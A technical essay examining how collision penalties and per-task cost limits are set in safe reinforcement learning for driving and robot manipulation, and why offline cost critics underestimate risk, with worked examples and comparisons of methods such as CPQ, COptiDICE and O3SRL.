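Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. If *p* is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10*p* = 90(1 − *p*). This gives *p* = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car travels 9.5 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than once every 9.5 km therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked, even though the penalty for a crash is nine times the reward for a successful trip.

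None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest of them, driving was still worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. The estimate is rough, because it multiplies the rate of police-reported crashes at that age by 37 to account for alcohol. One of the nine papers dealt with a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards, but neither this nor the rough estimate comes close to accounting for a 2,000-fold difference.

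The indifference point shows which choice earns more reward when the car can avoid danger only by giving up the trip. It does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because even a tiny penalty is enough to make the car avoid a collision when doing so loses no time.

By the same formula, a designer who wanted to require 100,000 km between crashes on 1 km trips worth 10 each would need a crash penalty of about one million. But all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove to their satisfaction. A reward chosen this way may suit one algorithm and one length of training without reflecting how bad a crash is.

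Since 2021, reward design has changed more in its structure than in its numbers. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives an agent 1 for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road. Collisions do not end the episode, so an agent that collides once and still arrives earns 0.25, more than it would earn by staying put.

Other papers from 2025 chose similar proportions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 100 for arrival and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses 25 for arrival, −10 for a collision with a vehicle, and −15 for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. If we count only these terms and assume 1 km trips that a crash ends halfway, the indifference point for the first paper is 1 km per crash.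 For the second, it is 0.9 km per crash with a vehicle and 1.1 km per crash with a pedestrian or cyclist. Both papers also control risk by means outside the reward, so these figures describe only their rewards. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a larger penalty, such as −3,000, but one cannot tell whether that is strict without knowing the reward's other terms.

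One newer design prevents progress from offsetting a crash, at least over a short period. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which trains driving policies offline, scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the return for the whole period becomes −5, whatever progress the car made, and it gets no credit for anything that might follow. Otherwise the reward multiplies progress by factors for comfort, speed, lane position and the time left before a possible collision, so poor driving reduces the reward for progress. Someone still has to choose the value of −5.

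Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the driving rewards they reviewed added their terms together. They found no comprehensive framework for checking such rewards, and the closest was a list of manual checks by Knox and colleagues. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest ranking the rules instead of weighting them, so that no amount of comfort could make up for a collision. Ranking avoids the choice of weights, but it does not let the designer specify how much collision risk is acceptable, and a car on a public road cannot reduce that risk to zero.

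### What can be said for penalties

One argument for a low collision penalty is that a car drives badly early in training, so it may learn from a severe penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The case for a low penalty is also weaker in offline learning, because the agent does not gather its own experience.

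The more serious defence is that the weights in these papers were arbitrary and better ones are available. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the reward is the expected net benefit to everyone the trip affects. For deaths, they point to the *value of a statistical life*, which governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks. The US Department of Transportation set this value at $11.6 million for 2020. At that price, a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60, so a car should not attempt it to save $2 worth of time.

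If such penalties are set correctly, a cost limit can reduce the total benefit. Suppose the danger of a close pass in task A warrants a penalty of 3 units of reward. Overtaking then brings a net gain of 3 over following, so the car should always overtake, and with a limit of 0.3 it loses 2.1 units of benefit per episode. A limit makes sense when the designer does not know the right penalty, or when exceeding the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefit.

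For now the price is usually unknown, because a count of unsafe steps can't be converted into a number of deaths to multiply by $11.6 million. Knox and colleagues present their proposal as a direction for research and say they know of no driving work that has optimised this kind of financial objective.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that cost limits make designers more accountable. A designer who raises a limit from 10 to 20 has visibly relaxed a requirement, and anyone can check the policy against the old limit. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, such as smooth steering and low fuel use in driving. They also accept that a policy can meet its limit in training and exceed it on new data, though a penalty offers no better protection.

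The argument for limiting collisions instead of penalising them depends on the limit having a justification. A regulator could derive a limit from how far human drivers travel between crashes, but one a researcher picks for convenience is as arbitrary as a penalty weight.

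## What changes when every task has its own cost limit?

A designer who trains one policy for several tasks has to decide whether to set a separate cost limit for each task or one limit for all of them combined. The choice affects which risks the policy takes and who bears them.

### The objective with and without limits

Suppose there are *M* tasks, and write *R*<sub>m</sub>(π) for the expected return of policy π in task *m*. The standard multi-task objective, which Guan and colleagues take as their starting point, is the return averaged over tasks:

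$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m(\pi).$$

They write it as an average over a distribution of tasks, which comes to the same thing when every task is equally likely. Definition 1 in their paper keeps this average and adds a condition for every cost in every task:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{m,i}(\pi)\le\kappa_{m,i}\;\text{ for every task } m \text{ and every cost } i .$$

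Here *C*<sub>m,i</sub>(π) is the expected total of cost *i* in task *m*, and κ<sub>m,i</sub> is its limit. The definition also requires the learner to train on a fixed set of records from each task. Nine driving tasks with one cost each have nine limits, or 27 if the designer counts collisions, road departures and speeding separately.

A policy can still trade return in one task for return in another, but it must now meet the cost limit in every task. Suppose a change to the policy raises the return in task A by 2 and lowers it in task B by 1. The mean return rises by 0.5, so the change is an improvement. But if the change also raises the cost in task A from 0.3 to 0.31, which is over that task's limit, the new policy is ruled out. Neither a higher return in either task nor a lower cost in task B can make up for exceeding the limit.

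No similar limit protects the reward of an individual task, so a policy can fail completely at one task and still have the highest average reward. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Pareto optimality instead. A safe policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other safe policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Such a policy may still do badly at one task if improving there would make it worse on another objective. A designer who wants a minimum level of performance in each task has to add it as a further constraint. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) allows constraints on both performance and safety, although it studies a simpler problem in which choices don't affect later states.

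If the policy can tell the tasks apart and its network is large enough to act independently in each, the constrained problem splits into *M* separate problems. What the car does behind the lorry has no effect on the arm's return or cost, so the best multi-task policy combines the best policy for each task. The reason for training a single policy is then practical. Xue, Zhang and colleagues, who introduce a method called CoPDT in *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, argue that separate policies take too much computation and ignore what the tasks have in common, which matters when data are scarce.

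### One limit for all tasks together

Suppose the designer requires only that the cost averaged over the two small tasks stay at or below 0.3. If the car overtakes with probability *p* and the arm reaches directly with probability *q*, the condition is *p* + *q* ≤ 0.6, and the mean reward is

$$\tfrac12\big[(4+6p)+(4+2q)\big]=4+3p+q .$$

Each unit of probability moved from *q* to *p* leaves the average cost unchanged and raises the mean reward by 2. The best policy therefore has *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.

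| Requirement | Car overtakes | Arm reaches directly | Cost in A, B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at most 0.3 in each task | 30% | 30% | 0.3, 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Average cost at most 0.3 | 60% | Never | 0.6, 0 | 5.8 |

The pooled limit raises the mean reward from 5.2 to 5.8, but it also lets the car incur twice the cost that its own limit would allow, because the arm incurs less than its share.

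When a limit applies only to the average cost across tasks, the amount by which a policy can exceed it on one task can grow with the number of tasks. With nine driving tasks and an average limit of 10, the total allowance is 90. The highest episode cost in DSRL's driving data is 85, so a policy could average 85 on one task and still meet the pooled limit if its average costs on the other eight totaled no more than 5.

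There is a reasonable case for pooling, since both policies in the table produce the same expected number of unsafe steps over the two tasks and the pooled one gets more done. A company that wants to limit total collisions across its fleet of cars might sensibly allow more risk where it saves the most time. But pooling assumes that unsafe steps are equally bad in every task, and a close pass beside a lorry is hardly equivalent to a near miss with a glass. It also doesn't account for who is at risk, since making the glass safer does nothing to protect the lorry driver.

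Even if all unsafe steps are equally bad, pooling has another weakness, because the average cost depends on how often each task occurs. If nine out of ten episodes in deployment are task A, the pooled policy's average cost rises from 0.3 to 0.54. A policy whose cost is at most 0.3 in each task also averages at most 0.3 under any mix of tasks, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. Separate limits are therefore safer when nobody knows in advance how often the agent will face each task.

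A limit for each task still pools cost across the different situations within that task. Guan and colleagues describe the hard MetaDrive roads as containing T-junctions, roundabouts and ramps. A car with a cost limit of 25 on those roads may incur nearly all of its cost at roundabouts. If the designer gave roundabouts their own limit, or made them a separate task with the same limit per episode, the car could not shift its allowance between road features as freely. Choosing where to divide tasks is therefore partly a safety decision, although in DSRL the divisions follow from the simulator's road and traffic settings.

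### A different limit or a different cost

Xue and colleagues distinguish two ways that tasks' safety requirements can differ. Tasks may share a cost function but have different limits, such as 10 and 100 unsafe steps per episode, or they may have different cost functions. In their example of different cost functions, one task adds a cost of 1 whenever the robot's speed exceeds 1.0, and another only when it exceeds 2.0. Their driving examples are speed limits that depend on the lane, which change the cost function, and a changing fuel allowance, which changes the limit.

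Changing the limit affects whether a recorded episode exceeds it, but not the episode's cost. An episode with a cost of 15 is over a limit of 10 and within a limit of 100. Changing the speed threshold, however, can change the cost. A robot that moves at a steady speed of 1.5 for 1,000 steps has a cost of 1,000 under the lower threshold and zero under the higher one.

Adjusting the limit cannot make up for using the wrong cost function. If the designer has only the cost with the lower threshold and wants to allow the robot that moves at 1.5, the limit must be at least 1,000. That limit would also allow a robot that moves at 3.0 throughout, which has the same cost of 1,000 but exceeds the higher threshold at every step. A single number is therefore enough to give a policy a different limit, but for a different cost function the policy needs some information about which events count.

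Xue and colleagues test both differences, separately and together, on 26 navigation and velocity tasks from DSRL, none of them from MetaDrive, with limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80. Guan and colleagues use nine driving tasks that differ in their roads and traffic but share one definition of cost. They define the problem so that each task can have its own limit, and they note that their trained model accepts different limits for different tasks, but they apply the same limit to all nine in their experiments.

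*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents COSTA, a method for the opposite case, where tasks share their states, actions, dynamics and reward and differ only in the cost function. (Its first author is Cong Guan, not Jiayi Guan, who led the CDCP paper.) This isolates the problem of recognising what is dangerous, because two tasks can look identical until the agent does something that is unsafe in only one of them. After training, the agent is given a task without being told which one it is, and has to identify it by acting.

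### Who posed the problem first?

Guan and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to establish the objective of multi-task offline safe reinforcement learning, and that theirs is the first attempt to learn such policies from offline data. The second claim is too broad, because COSTA, which appeared at a conference in May 2024, trained policies on fixed datasets from several tasks with different safety constraints. The COSTA paper claims to be the first on offline safe *meta*-reinforcement learning, a closely related but harder problem in which the agent must adapt to a task it cannot identify beforehand.

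COSTA's training objective is an average over tasks, and its general statement of a constrained problem covers one task at a time. The paper does not give a single objective with a limit for every cost in every task.

CoPDT comes closer still. Xue and colleagues call the problem "multi-task offline safe RL" and give every task its own cost function and limit, though they too write the constrained objective for a single task. It is unclear whether their work predates that of Guan and colleagues. CoPDT cites work from 2025, while CDCP cites nothing later than 2024, so CDCP may be older despite its publication in 2026. CDCP cites neither COSTA nor CoPDT. The formula with separate limits may well be CDCP's own contribution, but researchers were already studying the general problem.

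### What adds cost in driving and manipulation

Driving papers count some combination of collisions, leaving the road or lane, and speeding toward the cost, but they differ in how much each event adds. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a MetaDrive car incurs the same cost of 1 whether it hits another vehicle, a cone, a roadblock or a warning sign.

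*Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2023) sets a cost of 1 for each collision or lane departure and makes the cost of speeding depend on the excess:

$$c_{\text{speed}}=\max\{0,\;0.02\,(v-v_{\text{limit}})\}.$$

A car that is 10 units over the speed limit incurs a cost of 0.2 per step, so five such steps add as much cost as one collision. The cost limit per episode is 1. According to the paper, an episode with a cost below 1 contained no collision or lane departure, because either would have added 1. An average cost below 1 over several episodes does not rule out either event.

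Adding these events into one total recreates the pooling problem within a single task. If the limit applies to the sum, a car that avoids five steps of speeding can collide once more and stay within the limit. A designer who would never accept that trade has to set a separate limit on collisions.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate allowance for each cost, which starts at that cost's limit and falls as the cost accumulates. For each cost, a separate critic estimates how much more of it an action will lead to. An action is permissible only if it is safe under every allowance. For example, a car with plenty of speeding allowance left but no collision allowance could drive fast on an empty road but not squeeze past a lorry.

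*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) also gives each cost within a task its own limit. The paper notes that these limits can conflict, because a return achievable under one may be too high for another. It also notes that, in methods that train by updating shared network parameters, different constraints can push those parameters in inconsistent directions.

Manipulation requires contact, so the cost function has to distinguish intended contact from unintended contact. MetaDrive can use one definition of a collision on every road, but no single definition of contact would work for every task in a kitchen. An arm that pushes a box has to touch it, while an arm in another task must not touch a glass.

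Excessive force is another natural cost. Its threshold would have to vary with the object, since a grip that suits a metal bolt would crush an egg. Similarly, in the new velocity tasks Xue and colleagues designed, the speed threshold varies with the robot's body, from 0.18 for a swimming robot to 3.05 for a running one.

Dropped and damaged objects are harder to record than collisions. A collision detector doesn't register a plate that slips from the gripper, and a cracked cup may look intact to a camera. If these events aren't labeled in the data, there is no cost to limit. In *SafeDojo*, for instance, a dropped object would lower the safe success rate only if it caused a collision or made the task fail. A designer could add a cost of 1 for a drop and another cost for force above a threshold, each with its own limit, but these events might still not capture the harm that matters.

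### Putting different tasks on the same scale

Returns differ between tasks for reasons largely unrelated to how well the agent performs. For example, a longer road offers more reward for distance. In the small tasks, always taking the risk adds 6 to the reward in task A but only 2 in task B, so the same change in the probability of risky behaviour changes the mean reward three times as much in A. Costs also differ in scale, because some tasks last longer, some contain more hazards, and the events that count towards the cost vary between tasks.

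To compare returns across tasks, Liu and colleagues subtract the lowest return observed in a task from each of its returns and divide by the difference between the highest and lowest. In both small tasks, this gives the cautious action a reward of 0 and the risky action a reward of 1, so the mean normalised reward is (*p* + *q*)/2. Before normalisation, the best policy under the pooled limit gave the car the whole allowance. After normalisation, every policy with *p* + *q* = 0.6 ties for best, so the choice of reward scale affects which task may take the risk.

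With separate limits, the best policy takes the risk 30 per cent of the time in each task, both before and after normalisation. This is another advantage of separate limits, but only if the network can handle each task independently. When tasks compete for the capacity of a shared network, those with larger rewards can still dominate training.

Costs need different treatment because they have limits. Dividing a cost and its limit by the same positive number never changes which policies are within the limit. Liu and colleagues divide by the limit, whereas Guan and colleagues divide by the highest total cost for the task and give the result to the policy as an input. If that maximum is the highest total in DSRL's records, a limit of 25 becomes about 0.29 on the easy and hard roads and 0.5 on the medium roads, where the maximum is lower. Guan and colleagues then multiply by a correction factor.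 The same limit is therefore looser on the medium roads, relative to the range of recorded driving.

Averaging normalised costs across tasks can hide a breach of one task's limit. The pooled policy for the small tasks has a cost of twice the limit in task A and zero in task B, so its average is exactly 1, which counts as within the limit. Ni and colleagues avoid this by reporting the largest ratio of cost to limit, which would be 2 here. Averaging over tasks also hides breaches in the published results for CDCP.

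Ratios, and averages of them, are also a poor guide to how many unsafe events occurred. Exceeding a limit of 10 by ten events gives a ratio of 2, but exceeding a limit of 40 by ten events gives only 1.25. An average over several limits therefore depends most heavily on performance under the strictest one, which may be what a safety researcher wants.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Adding limits can leave no policy that satisfies them all. Suppose that following the lorry in task A has an expected cost of 0.1, because the lorry sometimes brakes sharply, and that the designer sets a limit of 0.05 in each task. Even the most cautious driving would then exceed the limit. If the limits are strict, the multi-task problem has no solution, although the arm could easily meet its own limit by taking the detour. A pooled limit of 0.05 would have a solution, since the car's cost of 0.1 and the arm's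 cost of 0 average to 0.05, but the average would not show that task A is more dangerous than the designer intended to allow.

The problem may not show up during training. If the algorithm adjusts a multiplier for each task with a step size of 1, the multiplier for task A rises by at least 0.05 in every round and never converges. With separate networks, the car would follow the lorry every time and the arm would be unaffected. In a shared network, the growing penalty for task A could eventually override what the network learns about task B.

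Theorists usually assume that some policy can meet every limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adopts Slater's condition, which requires a policy strictly within every limit, and remarks that such a policy is often available in practice. A policy that keeps the car parked may well satisfy the condition, but it is useless for driving. The condition also excludes limits of zero, because a cost that is never negative cannot be strictly below zero. Paternain and colleagues' result on Lagrangian methods therefore offers no guarantee when the collision limit is zero, though the method may still work in a particular case.

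With a limit of zero, CDCP had an average cost of 1.28 across the nine driving tasks. Guan and colleagues call this very close to zero, which is fair compared with the costs of 20 or more that the model incurs at its usual limits, but it still exceeds the limit. Another policy might have met the limit, so the result doesn't prove that zero was impossible. The ratio of cost to limit doesn't help to judge the size of the breach, because it depends on the small number that Liu and colleagues add to both the cost and the limit to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 1, a cost of 1.28 gives a ratio of 2.28, and if it is 0.1, the ratio is 13.8.

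For now, researchers set the limits themselves, and they choose different ones for the same driving tasks. Liu and colleagues vary theirs from 10 to 40 to see how well each algorithm adapts. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses 10 for all nine MetaDrive tasks and for eight tasks with simple robots. Guan and colleagues train CDCP with a limit of 25, and its average cost of about 23 would be more than twice a limit of 10. These differences suggest that the limits are conventions for comparing algorithms, not estimates of how much danger is acceptable.

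Giving every task the same cost limit is also a design choice, because the same limit can be stricter for some tasks than for others. A limit of 10 per episode, for example, allows less cost per kilometre on a long road than on a short one. With separate limits, a designer can keep the risk per kilometre equal by raising the limit in proportion to the road's length, or require more care outside a school by lowering it there, provided that the policy can learn from its recorded data how to meet each limit.

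## Why is a cost limit hard to learn from recorded data?

Recordings show what earlier drivers and robots did and the costs that resulted. A new policy will act differently, so the learner has to estimate the cost of behaviour that nobody has observed. If the estimate is too low, the policy can exceed its limit, and nobody will find out until the policy is in use.

### How a cost critic learns

The usual tool is a *cost critic*, a network *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) that estimates the future cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. It trains on recorded steps, each with a state *s*, an action *a*, a cost *c* and a next state *s*′. The record gives the cost of that one step, and the critic has to supply the rest. The algorithm therefore asks the current policy which action *a*′ it would take in *s*′, looks up the critic's estimate for that action, and forms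 a target:

$$y = c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a').$$

It then moves *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) closer to *y* and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. Researchers call this *bootstrapping* because each estimate builds on another. After enough passes, a collision late in an episode raises the estimates for the steps that led to it.

The difficulty comes from *a*′, the only part of the target that the policy chooses. Suppose the recorded cars always followed the lorry on a certain bend, but the policy now chooses to overtake there. No recorded step shows the result of overtaking, so no target corrects the critic's estimate for it. The network extrapolates that estimate from other actions, and the algorithm carries it, multiplied by γ, into the estimate for the previous step.

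With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 3 lowers the estimate ten steps earlier by about 2.7. Small errors also accumulate, so if every target is too low by 0.03, the estimates end up too low by 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3.

An agent that learns by trial and error would eventually overtake on the bend and discover the true cost. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner has no such opportunity.

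### Why the errors favour dangerous actions

A critic whose cost estimates are right on average can still lead the policy to choose an action that exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 3 and ten unseen actions each have a true cost of 5. The critic's estimates err by up to 3 in either direction, so they lie between 2 and 8. One action has an estimate of 2, which is within the limit, so the policy picks it even though its true cost is 2 above the limit.

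This is likely to happen. If the ten errors are independent and evenly spread, each estimate has a one-in-six chance of being 3 or less. The chance that at least one is that low is 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or 84 per cent, and the lowest of the ten averages about 2.5. With two actions, the chance would be 31 per cent. A car can choose among far more than ten combinations of steering and acceleration, but a network makes similar errors for similar actions, so the combinations don't all count as separate chances of a low estimate.

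*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same effect for reward, where maximisation selects the most optimistic error and so leads to overestimates. Minimising cost leads to underestimates instead. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that the minimum of several noisy estimates is on average no higher than the true minimum, even if the noise averages zero. The paper also compares critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes for two algorithms that learn by trial and error, one of them the PID Lagrangian method. The critics consistently underestimated cost across environments. An offline learner probably does worse because it cannot collect new data that could correct its estimates, as those agents did, though the experiment did not test one.

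The same error does less harm in a reward estimate than in a cost estimate. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) observe in *COptiDICE* that reward estimates can be useful as long as they rank actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms. If a critic adds 3 to the estimated reward of every action, the policy makes the same choices, but if it subtracts 3 from every estimated cost, an action with a true cost of 5 is estimated at 2 and passes a limit of 3.

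Errors in estimated reward or cost matter when they change the ranking of actions, but overestimating reward may only make the car late, while underestimating cost may make it crash. Training also pushes the policy toward actions whose cost is underestimated, because a high-reward action that breaks the limit becomes attractive once its estimated cost is low enough.

A cautious method therefore underestimates reward and overestimates cost. Xu and colleagues train two critics for reward and use the lower estimate, but they don't do this for cost, because the lower of two cost estimates would make dangerous actions look safer. *VOCE*, by Guan, Chen and colleagues, derives a lower bound for reward and an upper bound for each kind of cost. The safety margin in the cost bound has to be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings. An action with 4 recordings needs five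 times the margin of one with 100, and no finite margin is enough for an action with none.

Setting a separate limit for each task and each cost increases the number of estimates that can be wrong. Suppose each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being low enough that the policy exceeds that limit. If the errors are independent, the chance of exceeding at least one limit across the nine MetaDrive tasks is 37 per cent with one limit per task and 75 per cent with three. Sharing data by training the tasks together may make each estimate more accurate, but a shared network can also be wrong about several tasks at once. Each extra upper bound used as a precaution is also another chance to reject a harmless action.

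### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

A designer could train a cost critic to keep the policy within the cost limit and also require the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that these two requirements can conflict. Suppose the recorded drivers in task A overtook 60 per cent of the time, and the policy may differ from them by at most 10 percentage points. The policy must then overtake at least half the time, which gives an expected cost of at least 0.5 and exceeds the limit of 0.3. Deleting the overtakes from the data would resolve the conflict but also remove the examples that earned the most reward.

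Estimation error is still a problem when a method imitates only recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* models the error in an action's advantage as normally distributed. If this error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, it multiplies the weight exp(β*A*) by exp(β²σ²/2) on average. With β = 3 and σ = 1, that is a factor of 90. Rarely recorded actions tend to have the noisiest estimates, so they can receive far too much weight.

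Xu and colleagues' method, Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ), treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe. To detect them, it trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded state and action into a short random code. Training makes the codes of familiar actions resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. If an action's code differs from that distribution by more than a threshold, CPQ classifies the action as out-of-distribution.

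CPQ then trains the cost critic to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where ν stands for the out-of-distribution actions that the policy proposes. The first term fits the records, and the second raises the estimated cost of those actions. The weight α grows until their average estimate reaches 1.5 times the limit. With a limit of 3 the target is 4.5, so an unseen action whose estimate rose from 2 to 4.5 would no longer pass.

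The reward critic changes as well. Its update becomes

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\Big],$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit κ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a step earns 1, and the policy's next action promises another 10. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the next action's estimated cost is over the limit, the target is just 1, so the critic gives no credit for reward that depends on an unsafe action. Finally, the policy maximises the reward estimate multiplied by the same indicator.

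CPQ uses the cost critic only for this yes-or-no test. The artificially high cost estimates spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data. The method worked poorly when Xu and colleagues tried using a multiplier to weigh these distorted estimates against reward.

The test also has drawbacks. In task A, it rejects overtaking however rarely the car does it, because overtaking has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.3. CPQ would always follow and earn a reward of 4, although the best policy within the limit sometimes overtakes and earns 5.8. Replacing future reward with zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. In MetaDrive, where a crash has a reward of −5, using zero could make an action look better than it is.

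Xu and colleagues prove that CPQ can push the estimated cost of out-of-distribution actions above the limit. Their proof requires each of these actions to have a nonzero probability in the data, however small, so it doesn't cover actions that never appear.

### Reweighting what was recorded

COptiDICE estimates the cost of a policy from recorded actions alone. It uses the occupation measure, which is the share of discounted time that an agent spends in each combination of state and action. For each recorded step, it learns a weight *w*, which is the new policy's share for that state and action divided by the share in the data. The policy's average cost per step is then the average of *w* × *c* over the records, where *c* is the cost of each recorded step.

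Suppose 50 of 100 recorded episodes in task A contain an overtake. To represent a policy that overtakes 30 per cent of the time, we weight each overtake by 0.6 and each decision to follow by 1.4. The estimated cost is 50 × 0.6 × 1/100 = 0.3, which is correct.

In longer episodes the weights have to be consistent with one another. A car can't spend more time at a roundabout without also driving more often on the roads that lead there. Lee and colleagues impose this as a constraint, and subtract a penalty of strength α for moving away from the recorded distribution. The best weights are then

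$$w=\max\!\Big(0,\,(f')^{-1}\big(e/\alpha\big)\Big),\qquad e=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\nu(s')-\nu(s),$$

where ν(*s*) now stands for the learned value of a state, λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and (*f*′)<sup>−1</sup> is an increasing function that depends on the form of the penalty. A step gets more weight when its reward, after a deduction for cost, is better than the state's value led the learner to expect. With several costs, each has its own multiplier. In principle, the learner solves a single convex problem instead of training a policy, its critics and a multiplier against one another.

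A cost estimated from a finite dataset is uncertain, and Lee and colleagues found that keeping the estimate itself under the limit can still lead to violations. COptiDICE therefore keeps an upper bound on the cost under the limit. To compute the bound, it reweights the recorded steps to make the estimated cost as high as possible, while keeping the reweighted data within a distance ε of the original. For example, if six of 20 recorded overtakes had a cost of 1 and the rest had a cost of 0, the plain estimate is 0.3, but the upper bound with ε = 0.09 is about 0.5.

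In Lee and colleagues' own experiments, COptiDICE was better than the methods they compared it with at both meeting cost constraints and earning reward. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods of this type can give every action in a recorded state a weight of zero, which leaves the policy with nothing to imitate there. Newer variants avoid this and earn more reward by simplifying the training, but their weights no longer give a valid cost estimate, because they measure how much more often the policy chooses an action once it is in a state, but not how much more often it reaches that state.

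For example, suppose cars reach a dangerous junction in 20 per cent of recorded episodes and incur a cost of 1 each time. A new policy behaves identically at the junction, so the weight there is 1, but it reaches the junction in 80 per cent of episodes. The estimated cost is therefore 0.2 per episode, while the true cost is 0.8. Kim and colleagues correct for this factor of 4 by estimating how much more or less often the new policy visits each state.

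### Adjusting the multiplier without a separate cost estimate

Lagrangian methods usually estimate the policy's cost each time they update the multiplier λ, so errors in the estimates can carry over from one update to the next. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, October 2025) introduced O3SRL, which instead chooses λ from a short list of values. The paper's main experiments use five values between 0 and 5.

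For the chosen λ, O3SRL replaces each recorded reward with *r* − λ(*c* − (1 − γ)κ). The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the limit κ over the steps. With κ = 5 and γ = 0.99, it equals 0.05 per step, so at λ = 4 the reward rises by 0.2 for a step with no cost and falls by 3.8 for a step with a cost of 1. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains on these rewards for ten updates, after which O3SRL changes the probability of choosing each λ and draws a λ again.

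O3SRL lowers the probability of choosing a multiplier λ that produced a high value, because the dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian. When the policy exceeds its cost limit, a large λ produces low values, so O3SRL chooses large multipliers more often and training puts more weight on cost.

O3SRL still relies on a learned estimate of the penalised return, so errors in that estimate for unseen actions can affect it. The theory applies to an average of the policies from all rounds, but the practical version keeps only the last policy, which could always overtake in task A.

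Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on the eight DSRL tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym with a strict cost limit of 5. They trained each policy on one task. The table gives the normalised reward, and the cost divided by the limit.

| Task | CPQ: reward | Cost | COptiDICE: reward | Cost | O3SRL: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 2.20 | 0.53 | 10.83 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
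| DroneRun | 0.29 | 2.35 | 0.68 | 15.02 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| AntRun | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 3.26 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 9.41 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 10.82 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 3.68 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 17.40 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

O3SRL was the only one of the nine methods compared that stayed within the cost limit on average in every task. CPQ stayed within the limit in five tasks, but earned near-zero or negative reward in three of them. COptiDICE stayed within the limit only in CarRun, so its upper bound gave little protection under such a strict limit.

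The averages don't show the variation between training runs. In DroneRun, O3SRL's cost over three runs had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Two runs with no cost and one at about twice the limit would give these figures.

### Changing the data

A learner that stays close to its data repeats the data's faults. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues call a dataset *tempting* if its behaviour earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit, and *conservative* if its behaviour earns less reward at a lower cost. Staying close to tempting data leads to violations of the limit, while staying close to conservative data earns less reward than the limit allows. In their tests, sampling the better episodes more often helped when the data covered a wide range of behaviour, but not when it contained too few good episodes.

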